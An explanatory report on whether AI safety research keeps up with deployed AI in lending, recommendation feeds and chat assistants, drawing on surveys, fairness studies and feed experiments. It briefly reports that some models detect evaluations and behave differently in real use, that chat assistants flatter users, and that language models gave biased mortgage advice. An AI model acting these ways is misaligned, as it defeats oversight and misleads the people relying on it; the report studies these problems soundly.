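# Whether AI safety research can keep pace with the commercial use of AI in everyday decisions

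## What it would mean for safety research to keep pace

AI safety research is work to find, explain or reduce harm from AI systems. Companies now use these systems in many everyday decisions, the routine choices that ordinary people make or that others make about them, such as whether a bank approves a loan, which video plays next, or which of two insurance policies to buy. A system can still have faults when a company deploys it, which means putting it into use with real customers or the public. Roughly, research keeps pace if people find and repair those faults as fast as companies deploy new systems.

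Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether safety research can keep pace, because they count different work as safety research or measure pace differently.

### The systems

A predictive model uses facts about a person or event to produce an estimate, usually a probability. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay, and the lender refuses applicants above a set cut-off or charges them more for the loan. One fault to look for is disparate impact, where a model looks neutral but gives one protected group markedly worse results.

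A recommender system selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do, such as click, watch to the end or buy. Unlike a repayment forecast, a ranked list has no right answer to check it against. Any harm it does may only show over months of use.

A large language model produces text in reply to text. A chat assistant is a product that uses such a model to answer questions in conversation, and an agent also takes actions, such as placing an order. People can ask these systems about nearly anything, so no fixed set of test questions comes close to covering the range of real use. A typical fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

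It also matters whether a person makes the final decision. An automated decision takes effect without a person deciding, whereas in decision support a person decides after seeing the system's output. Feeds are automated almost by definition, since nobody at the company looks over each user's list. A chat assistant normally supports a decision that the user makes, but an agent that places the order itself is making an automated decision. Lending decisions can be either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, illustrates human oversight with an employer who uses an AI screening tool. A human must review every adverse decision, and candidates can ask for reconsideration. This review is meant to catch the system's errors, but if the reviewer passes 99 outputs in 100 at a glance, the decisions are in effect automated.

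### Before and after release

Researchers can study a model in the laboratory before release (pre-deployment research) or study a system while people use it (post-deployment research). Laboratory work is attractive because a fault repaired before release harms no customer.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that laboratory work cannot establish how a system behaves in use. A language model's output varies greatly with the prompt and the context, and some effects only build up over repeated use. Much of the finished product is also separate from the model. Developers sell access to their models through programming interfaces, and the products other companies build on them may lack the safeguards in the developers' own apps. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely these companies add safeguards themselves.

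Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a large expert review. To the extent that this happens, a good laboratory result is weaker evidence of how the product will behave in use.

Post-deployment research avoids these problems, but outside researchers have limited access to the data they need. The company holds the conversation logs, incident reports and internal test results. According to Strauss and colleagues, outsiders rely on patchy incident databases, chat data that is old or too aggregated, and what they can learn by testing the public version.

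### Which research counts

People use "AI safety" in a broad sense and a narrow one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines both. Under the broad Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work to reduce biased lending or invasions of privacy therefore counts. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also defines safety broadly, as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's narrower Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems, such as advanced models that escape human control.

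Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that researchers often claim to use the broad sense but work by the narrow one. They prefer the broad sense, partly because it shows what the field's scattered projects have in common and partly because it leads people to judge a project by the harm it might prevent. They think the choice matters in practice, because a field's boundary affects which researchers read each other's work and which experts are heard when governments set policy.

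There is also a decent argument for defining safety narrowly. If everything that makes a model more dependable counts as safety, ordinary product improvement inflates the total. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of papers from ten AI conferences, classifies general reliability work separately from safety. Silva does not favor the narrow definition but uses it because it determines which risks trigger action in the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

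The two senses also correspond, loosely, to two research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers with anticipated risks from what AI systems may become able to do. Both sets addressed concerns about transparency and weak governance. The safety set excluded papers on specific applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids. The same rule would exclude a study of how one lender's scoring model fails.

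How much research counts as safety depends heavily on the definition. Silva checked the narrow classification against a broader one by another team. Of the papers that the other team had called safety, Silva classified 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability and explanation, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Partly because definitions differ, published figures for safety's share of conference papers in 2025 vary widely. Silva's figure is 6.4%, while *Brainrot* (2026), which draws on an overlapping set of conferences, gives about 12%.

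Whether research is keeping up with AI in lending depends on how broadly safety research is defined. In the narrow sense, the safety literature is growing quickly but, almost by definition, none of it concerns credit scores. The expert review behind the press release above has the same gap. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) describes the review's subject as general-purpose systems, as opposed to models with a single function. The broad sense adds fairness studies to the research side, and perhaps also model risk management, the checks that banks and insurers apply to models before and during use. It also expands the deployment side, because every scoring model and every feed now needs someone to study it. The broader definition could therefore make research look closer to keeping pace or further from it.

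The broad sense of safety research is the right default for everyday decisions, because a wrongly refused loan is a harm whatever the research is called. Figures that cover only the narrow sense should be labeled as such. The two senses overlap in chat assistants, since the training methods that narrow-sense researchers study to control powerful models also shape what an assistant tells someone about a mortgage today.

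### Volume, lag and coverage

Volume is the amount of research, measured in papers, researchers or money. It is the easiest of the three tests to apply, and the trend is encouraging. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that the field's share of papers at three conferences has risen roughly 25-fold since 2019. But volume is also the test furthest from what customers care about, since fifty papers on the same laboratory benchmark may not fix anything.

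Lag is the time between a fault entering use and a working fix reaching the people affected. Someone has to notice the fault, trace its cause, build a repair and release it, and any of these steps can be delayed. A lender that corrects its model in March has not yet helped the applicants it wrongly refused in January, so for them the lag continues. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which has its own lag. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training that improved one property of a model, such as privacy, made another worse, such as fairness.

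Coverage is the share of deployed uses that someone has tested for the harms that matter in that particular use. A language model can pass every test for hate speech and still give terrible advice about pensions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial and in decline on bias, while outside evaluators did broader and more rigorous work. The review deliberately considers models apart from any particular use, on the grounds that testing a use takes knowledge of the setting that the model's developer often lacks. Full marks on every dimension it examined would therefore not show whether anyone had tested a pension adviser built on the model.

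The three tests can easily disagree. Silva's figures show rapid growth in volume but low coverage. Narrow-sense safety research grew about thirteenfold as a share of papers between 2020 and 2025, but only 0.8% of the safety papers from those years drew on deployed systems. A company that repairs every reported fault within a week but has tested only one product in twenty would have a short lag despite poor coverage. Its measured lag would also be too low, because the average leaves out faults that nobody finds. Conversely, an industry would have good coverage but a long lag if every firm tested for disparate impact, found it, and took years to act.

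### A backlog that grows while research catches up

An invented example shows how growth figures can mislead. Suppose companies launch 100 new uses of AI in the first year and researchers test 60. Launches grow 20% a year and tests grow 50%. After *t* years companies launch 100 × 1.2^*t* uses a year and researchers test 60 × 1.5^*t*. The two rates are equal when

*t* = ln(100/60) / ln(1.5/1.2) ≈ 2.3 years.

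Until then, every year adds more untested uses than it removes.

| Year | New uses | Tests researchers can run | Untested at year's end | Share of all uses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | 70 | 68% |
| 3 | 144 | 135 | 79 | 78% |
| 4 | 173 | 203 | 49 | 91% |
| 5 | 207 | 304 | 0 | 100% |

Although research grows two and a half times as fast as deployment from the start, the backlog nearly doubles, from 40 to 79. In year three, an optimist who cites the growth rates and a pessimist who cites the backlog are both correct. Coverage improves in every row. If researchers test the oldest cases first, a use launched at the end of year two waits about six months for its test, while one launched at the end of year three waits a little under five, even though the backlog is larger by then.

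The favorable result in year five depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers start with 10 tests instead of 60 and both growth rates stay the same, the lines take 10.3 years to meet, and the backlog peaks at about 1,500. If they start with 60 but each test is good for only a year, because companies keep changing their products, researchers have to test every use annually, old and new, and they don't manage that until year eleven. The table also treats all uses as equally important and every test as competent, and it leaves out the time needed to fix the problems that tests find.

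### Two short answers

The "hopelessly" in the claim that safety research is hopelessly behind means that the gap will stay open, which a large backlog today does not establish. There is respectable support for the view that research is behind now. Stanford HAI writes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment", and reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The incident count is weak evidence, however. Human editors compile it from submissions, and it favours English-language media and prominent cases, so a higher number could reflect more harm per use, more use or more reporting. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that there is no standardized data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time, so any conclusion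 about whether research is keeping pace should be tentative.

AI developers revise their models in response to testing and user feedback, as other companies do with their products, but this may not be enough to keep AI safe. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to see problems in deployed systems have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. Customers also complain only about faults they can see, and someone who gets flattering advice may well be pleased with it and not report it.

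Product testing should work best on faults that quickly lose the company money, and worst on faults that harm people who never learn of them. Both kinds occur in lending. A lender can count every default, but it has no record of the repayments that wrongly refused applicants would have made.

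## How machine-learning models decide who gets credit

Lenders have scored applicants with statistical models for decades, and US law has banned discrimination in lending for about fifty years. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about the checks that US lenders run because of this law. They think these checks are probably the longest-running practical example of algorithmic fairness work. Credit is therefore a favorable case for safety research. If testing and repair lag behind deployment even here, they probably lag further in fields where the law doesn't require anyone to check.

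### One application

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan of $8,000. The lender has her application form, which states her income and job, and her credit report, which lists her past loans, current balances and any missed payments. Some lenders also use her bank account transactions. The lender uses these records to calculate the model's input variables, such as how much of her card limit she uses and how long ago she opened her first account.

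US lenders usually screen the variables first. Staff remove protected characteristics, such as race, and look for proxies, which are variables that correlate closely enough with a protected characteristic to reveal it. A regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists, where red variables are banned from models and yellow ones need further analysis.

A machine-learning credit model derives its rules from the records of past borrowers who repaid or defaulted. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of 13 European banks in which most credit-scoring models use decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years, that leads to an estimate of default risk. A single tree gives a crude estimate, so a common technique called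 gradient boosting adds up the results of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), more than any other type of model.

The outputs of the trees add up to a score *s*, which converts into a probability of default *p*:

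*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

An average applicant at this lender has a 10% chance of defaulting, which corresponds to a score of −2.2. The woman's clean payment record lowers her score by 0.3. She also has a high card balance and a short credit history, which together raise it by 0.7. Her final score is −1.8, which corresponds to a 14% chance of defaulting.

Whether a 14% risk of default is too high depends on the loan. If the lender earns $900 when a borrower repays and loses $6,600 when one defaults, it breaks even on average when the probability of default, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*) × 900 = *p* × 6,600, which gives *p* = 12%. The lender sets its cutoff there and refuses her. It could instead charge her a higher interest rate. If that raised its earnings to $1,200, the break-even point would rise to about 15% and she would get the loan, provided the higher payments didn't make her more likely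 to default. So an overestimate of her risk can cost her money even if the lender approves her.

About 86 in 100 applicants with her estimate would repay, so the lender knowingly turns away many good customers. That alone doesn't show a fault in the model. The model is at fault if the true default rate for people like her is 8% rather than 14%, or if its estimates are reliable for one group and poor for another.

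US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant credit to tell her the principal reasons, specifically and accurately, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, which FinRegLab, a US research organization, drew up in discussions with banks. Finding the reasons is harder with decision trees than with a simple points table, because the variables interact. For example, a high balance alone might raise her risk score by 0.2 and a short credit history alone by 0.1, but the two together by 0.7. A popular method, Shapley values, adds the variables in every possible order and averages each one's effect. The balance adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its average is 0.4. The history adds 0.1 or 0.5, an average of 0.3. The notice will therefore list her high balance before her short history.

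A refusal notice can correctly explain how a model reached its estimate even if the estimate is wrong. For example, the notice may accurately list a short credit history as the reason for refusal, even if a short history is a poor guide to whether similar applicants repay. The Bank of England found in 2024 that 81% of UK financial firms using AI had some explanation method. This is reassuring about their ability to give reasons for refusals, but much less so about their ability to avoid errors.

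### How many lenders use these models

In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, 86% of 196 respondents reported using AI, compared with 75% of 118 two years earlier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the group of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full version.

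The 86% also covers any use of AI. Operations and IT accounted for the largest share of deployments, about 31%, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. In a reply to a parliamentary inquiry earlier in the year, the Bank of England still listed credit risk assessment among the "edge cases" that adoption was moving into.

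AI agents are common in UK finance but rarely have much authority. Legal 500 reports that 80% of respondents to the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes.

The European Central Bank (ECB) collects data from the large banks it supervises, 107 of them for 2023 and 110 for 2024. Singh and colleagues report a strong increase in AI use between the two years, including for credit scoring. The share of banks using AI for credit scoring may still be low. For the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), supervisors met 13 banks, ten of which used AI for this purpose. Those ten were about 67% of the supervised banks that had reported such a system in production, which implies a total of around 15, or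 roughly one in seven supervised banks.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a far higher figure. In its worldwide survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. Much of the difference could come from the survey's sample and how it defined use. The sample has 203 fintechs (financial technology companies) and only 149 traditional institutions, and a bank testing a model on old applications would count as a user. The definition of AI also matters. Singh and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether EU law will treat logistic regression, an older statistical method, as AI. A bank that has scored applicants that way for thirty years could therefore count as an AI user under some definitions but not others.

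FinRegLab says uncertainty about regulators' expectations, compliance and implementation has affected US lenders' adoption of machine learning, particularly among smaller and mid-sized banks.

All these percentages are shares of firms, but a customer would care more about shares of decisions. One large bank that approves small loans automatically may decide more applications in a week than a hundred small lenders do in a year. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten largest respondents to the UK survey accounted for 43% of the AI systems and 62% of the most important ones. Measuring coverage in lending would require data on how many applications each model decides and which models have been tested, and counting firms doesn't provide that data.

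It is also uncertain how much of the lending decision is automated. The banks in the ECB workshops described their credit models as support for human decisions, except for small retail loans, some of which they approve automatically. But they meant different things by a "human in the loop", and in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked, and so couldn't catch an error before it took effect. These are the banks' own accounts, and the ECB didn't treat the workshops as an assessment.

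### Errors and unequal results

Better prediction can help applicants, because a model that better separates good risks from bad ones identifies more people who fall below a lender's risk cutoff. In FinRegLab's simulations, machine-learning models raised approval rates by as much as 4% at risk thresholds that mainstream lenders would probably use. At 2023 volumes, that would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages.

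*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on millions of US mortgages to predict default with both traditional statistical models and machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market based on these predictions, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

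A result like this could arise because the model infers a borrower's race from other variables, or because it fits the relation between ordinary variables and default more flexibly, to the disadvantage of people whose finances look risky. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change mainly to flexibility. If they are right, the red and yellow lists will miss most of the problem, because the gap can grow even if no variable on the green list is a proxy for race.

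In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson found that widely used US credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for historically under-served groups. Most of the noise comes from the credit reports, which hold little information about people who have borrowed little, and only a small part comes from how the scoring model fits the data. They estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half.

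Suppose two applicants each have a true default risk of 6%, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%. The first has fifteen years of credit records, and the model estimates her risk correctly. The second has only one credit card, which she opened last year. The model has no data that distinguishes her from other people with one new card, 14% of whom default, so it estimates her risk at 14% and the lender refuses her. Because 14% is the correct average for the group, a test that compares predicted with actual defaults group by group would find no error, even though the lender would refuse every reliable payer in the group.

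Retraining the model on the same credit reports will not help this woman. The lender needs other information about her, such as how regularly money is deposited in her bank account, or it has to lend to some people like her and see whether they repay. Fixing the problem therefore depends more on data and money than on research on models.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) also tested language models from several leading companies on real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gaps were largest among applicants with low credit scores. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced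 the gap in interest rates.

Those models are now a few generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how a current model would behave. In this case, however, the research seems to have come before commercial use. None of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, citing development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

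US law distinguishes disparate treatment, deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, a disproportionate effect on a protected group. Lenders can justify disparate impact only by business necessity. A common test for it is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a model produces a large gap in approval rates, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap.

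Such alternatives can exist because different variables often carry much of the same information. The length of a credit history and the steadiness of a bank balance might both indicate how reliably someone pays, but one group may have shorter histories than another and equally steady balances. A model that relies more on balances than on history length would then predict about as well as one that does the reverse, and approve more of that group.

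In this invented case, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and makes 1,200 loans whichever model it uses. Of the 2,000 applicants, 200 would default if they got a loan. As before, each repaid loan earns $900 and each default costs $6,600.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 700 (70%) | 650 (65%) |
| Approved in group B | 500 (50%) | 550 (55%) |
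| Adverse impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Defaults among the 1,200 loans | 60 | 63 |
| Applicants classified correctly | 64.0% | 63.7% |
| Profit | $630,000 | $607,500 |

The gap between the groups narrows from 20 percentage points to 10. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points, so the two models look equivalent by that measure, but profit falls by 3.6%. Fifty people in group A also lose a loan they would otherwise have had.

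The main question is therefore how much worse an alternative may perform, and the law does not specify a number. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common tolerances. Some lenders accept a model that scores within one or two percentage points of the current one on their chosen measure. Others accept a model within the current one's margin of statistical error, or one that outperforms an earlier version of their own system. The alternative in the table would meet the first tolerance if the lender measures accuracy.

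Many lenders are stricter. Participants told Black and colleagues of modeling teams that would accept no loss of performance at all. One vendor described colleagues who treated a difference in the sixth decimal place as meaningful. Another found this inconsistent, with good reason, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to narrow a racial gap. Fair lending staff only advise, so an executive can decide that the alternative model isn't worth adopting and take the legal risk of keeping the original.

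The quality of the search also varies, even among firms that can truthfully report having done one. Most participants who described a search used drop-one analysis, in which they remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. With 40 variables, this produces 40 alternatives. It also tends to fail when two variables carry the same information, because the model can still get that information from the variable that remains. A few firms build thousands of candidate models with different design choices and pick the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%.

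Lenders also make it harder for themselves to correct bias in their models, partly because they fear disparate treatment claims. Many don't ask borrowers their race but estimate it from surname and address, using a method the US consumer finance regulator described in a white paper. Often only a separate compliance team is allowed to see these estimates. One engineer said the compliance team would tell the modelers to change a model without showing them the analysis, so they didn't know what to change. Another lender gives its modelers an automatic bias estimator but limits how many times they can run it, in case they use it to work out which borrowers belong to which group.

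Many lenders avoid the methods researchers have developed to make models fairer. Much of the fairness literature assumes that a modeler can use demographic data while building the model, and lenders' lawyers worry that using these methods would itself count as discrimination. Whether they read the law correctly is disputed, but the delay here is in adopting research that has already been done.

### Independent checks and frozen models

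Banks have a second set of checks, model risk management, which predates machine learning and is mainly meant to keep the bank solvent. According to FinRegLab, when US banks apply it to machine-learning models, validators independent of the developers check whether a model's logic makes sense and whether it has overfitted, meaning it has learned chance patterns in the old data that won't recur. The bank also documents its choices and, once the model is in use, monitors for changes in the applicants, the economy or the model's behavior.

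A model that keeps learning after it passes validation can become a different model. All the banks in the ECB workshops prevent this by freezing the model at deployment. Customers therefore get the same model that the validators tested, and a test result stays meaningful for longer than it would for a product that changes every few weeks.

A frozen model can become less accurate as conditions change. One trained on borrowers when interest rates were low may misjudge people whose payments have since doubled, and it will repeat the mistake on every application until someone notices. Frozen models therefore need good monitoring. The ECB's banks said that they monitor performance regularly and have experts review errors and biases, although few had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure.

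In the UK, however, Lewis Silkin reports that firms had stronger controls before deployment than after, with ongoing monitoring and periodic review significantly less common than human approval and pre-release checks. The survey covers every kind of AI system, and credit models may well get more attention than an internal search tool. If the pattern holds for lending, it would lengthen the lag for faults that develop after validation.

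Independent checks also depend on someone understanding the model. In the UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for vendor systems. For the most important vendor systems, according to Legal 500, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. European banks seem more likely to understand their credit-scoring models, since most of the ECB's banks built theirs in-house. Smaller lenders often can't do this, and FinRegLab notes that they tend to see an advantage in using a vendor's experience and systems.

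Lenders can introduce machine learning more cautiously by using a second-look model, which reviews only the applications that the traditional model has declined. The lender uses it only to turn refusals into approvals, so its errors can cost the lender money but can't deny anyone a loan they would otherwise have received. The lender also learns whether borrowers it would have refused repay their loans, which it normally can't observe.

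### Tools that some lenders use and others don't

Credit looks like a field where the methods exist but lenders apply them unevenly. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the discrimination laws told Black and colleagues that the lender had a designated fair lending unit and a required testing procedure. Few other organizations that deploy AI have both. The lenders usually tested the models closest to customers most thoroughly.

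Beyond this minimum, practice varies widely. One institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the existing differences. A lender whose records understate how well a group would repay can meet that standard while continuing to underestimate the group. Firms mostly test credit models for differences by race and sex because regulators have seemed satisfied with those two, although the law protects other characteristics. Companies that sell credit scores are entirely exempt from the rules, even though a fault in a widely used score affects the customers of many lenders.

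The interviews can't show how many lenders search well or badly. The researchers contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own networks, and 35 took part. People at firms with something to hide were presumably less willing to talk, so the findings may be too favorable. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 34% of firms cited AI-specific practices for data ethics, bias and fairness, another 40% cited general ones, and about a quarter cited none. But many of those firms don't lend to consumers.

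Participants were fairly clear that firms do bias testing because of regulation. They worried more about regulators' routine examinations than about lawsuits, and several doubted that firms would do the testing without regulation. A vendor who also knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would have to be made to do it. This suggests that publishing methods may not be enough to get firms to use them. It also means that the minimum level of testing could fall, since the US consumer finance regulator has recently removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation.

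Credit's relatively good position also depends on the type of model. A scoring model takes a few dozen or a few hundred inputs and produces one number, which lenders can later check against whether the borrower repaid, though only for people who got loans. Validators can trace how each input changes the estimate. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants from regulated firms doubted their usual approach to validation could continue unchanged as generative AI and agents spread, because tracing inputs to outputs no longer works well for systems this complex. They suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system may do. Monitoring after deployment is one of the areas where UK firms reported weaker controls.

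## How recommendation systems choose what people see

A platform that recommends posts or videos learns within seconds whether a user clicked, so its predictions are much easier to check than those of a credit-scoring model, where a lender may wait years to learn whether the model was right about a borrower. But the platform can't tell from a click whether the user was glad to have seen the post, or how a year of similar posts affected her opinions. Safety researchers who study recommender systems have to measure these slower effects, usually without the platform's records.

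### From many posts to one list

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its ranking code and several teams have experimented on its feed. When a user opens the app, the system first gathers a shortlist of posts it might show her, called candidates. According to the notes X published with its code, the candidates for its main "For You" feed come from the accounts she follows and from the rest of the platform.

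A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate item. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

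The system combines the predictions into a single score. If *p*₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and *w*₁ is the weight that the company gives it, and so on for *n* actions, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

In this invented example, post A is a photo of a friend's baby and post B is an insulting remark about a political party. The system predicts only likes and replies, and a like always has a weight of 1.

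| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The baby post ranks first if the company values likes and replies equally. The order flips when a reply counts 1.5 times as much as a like, so the insult ranks first if a reply counts 13 times as much. The predictions are identical in both cases, so someone who checked only their accuracy could not tell the two feeds apart.

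A weight of 13 is realistic. According to Social Media Today, a trade publication, X's earlier documentation gave a weight of 13.5 to a reply and 75 to a reply that the post's author then engages with.

The system sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments. X, for example, limits how many posts from one account a follower sees in a day.

Finally, the system learns from the user's response. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* (January 2026), X uses the last 128 posts a user engaged with to predict her interest in posts from outside her network. Suppose she replies to post B, calling it disgraceful. If that raises her predicted chance of replying to similar posts from 0.05 to 0.08, their score rises from 0.69 to 1.08, and she will see more of them tomorrow. The company can also retrain the model on everyone's recent behavior, which changes the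 predictions for all users.

### What the weights reward

Choosing the weights is a commercial decision. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test versions of a ranking algorithm on different groups of users to find the one that best keeps people coming back. A shop could use the same formula to rank products by the probability of a purchase, weighted by the profit on each. In both cases the ranking is chosen to increase what the company measures, whether or not the user benefits.

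Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts that the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, the difference in anger would move a tweet from the middle of the range to about the 68th percentile. The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

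Users in the audit didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them, which makes it harder to argue that the algorithm simply gives people what they want. However, they rated each tweet right after reading it, so the audit shows what the algorithm selected and how readers felt in the moment, but not whether their attitudes changed over months.

A more recent study of X, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), had similar results. It compared the posts in 715 users' feeds with each user's answers to a survey of personal values. The algorithmic feed was more likely to show posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers say this happens because people often engage with posts out of anger, and the platform counts the anger as interest.

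That explanation may not apply to all hostile content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The algorithm might therefore amplify hostility partly because it amplifies political posts.

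A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the tweets that each user had rated most highly. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have reinforced the views people already held, a problem similar to flattery by chat assistants.

### How much people see because of recommendations

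In July 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked active US users of X which feed they used (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About 76% said they used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% said they had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could check these answers directly only for people who installed a browser extension.

The extension also recorded the first 100 posts that each person would see in each feed. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Half of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes get news from social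 media.

The share of viewing, listening or buying that follows a recommendation is a poor measure of a recommender's influence, though a company can calculate it from its own logs. Suppose 30 of a shop's 100 sales follow a recommendation, but 20 of those buyers would have searched for the same product and bought it anyway. The recommendations then caused only 10 of the 30 sales.

YouTube's recommendations may have done less to lead viewers step by step to extreme political channels than many people first suspected. Later studies, as Milli and colleagues summarize them, showed that viewers often reached those channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions.

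A better test is to randomly assign people different recommendations and compare what they do. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. So the algorithm seems to keep some people on the app, but most would have kept using it without the algorithm.

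### Experiments on people's feeds

The largest question in this research has been whether ranking makes people more hostile to their political opponents. Researchers call this hostility affective polarization. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party or its supporters from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 US election, academics ran several experiments with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. Others showed fewer reshared posts, removed political advertisements, or ranked posts from like-minded sources lower. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as robust null effects on polarization and other political attitudes.

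Three later teams worked without the platforms' help. Gauthier and colleagues used the feed setting that X offers its users, while the other two built browser extensions that rearranged posts before people saw them.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Time with the changed feed | Main effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | About 7 weeks, 2023 | On: opinions on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no effect |
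| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts on X moved down or up | 1,256 | 7 days, 2024 | Down: 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party. Up: 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months, 2024–25 | Gap in warmth between own party and the other 1.5 degrees smaller |

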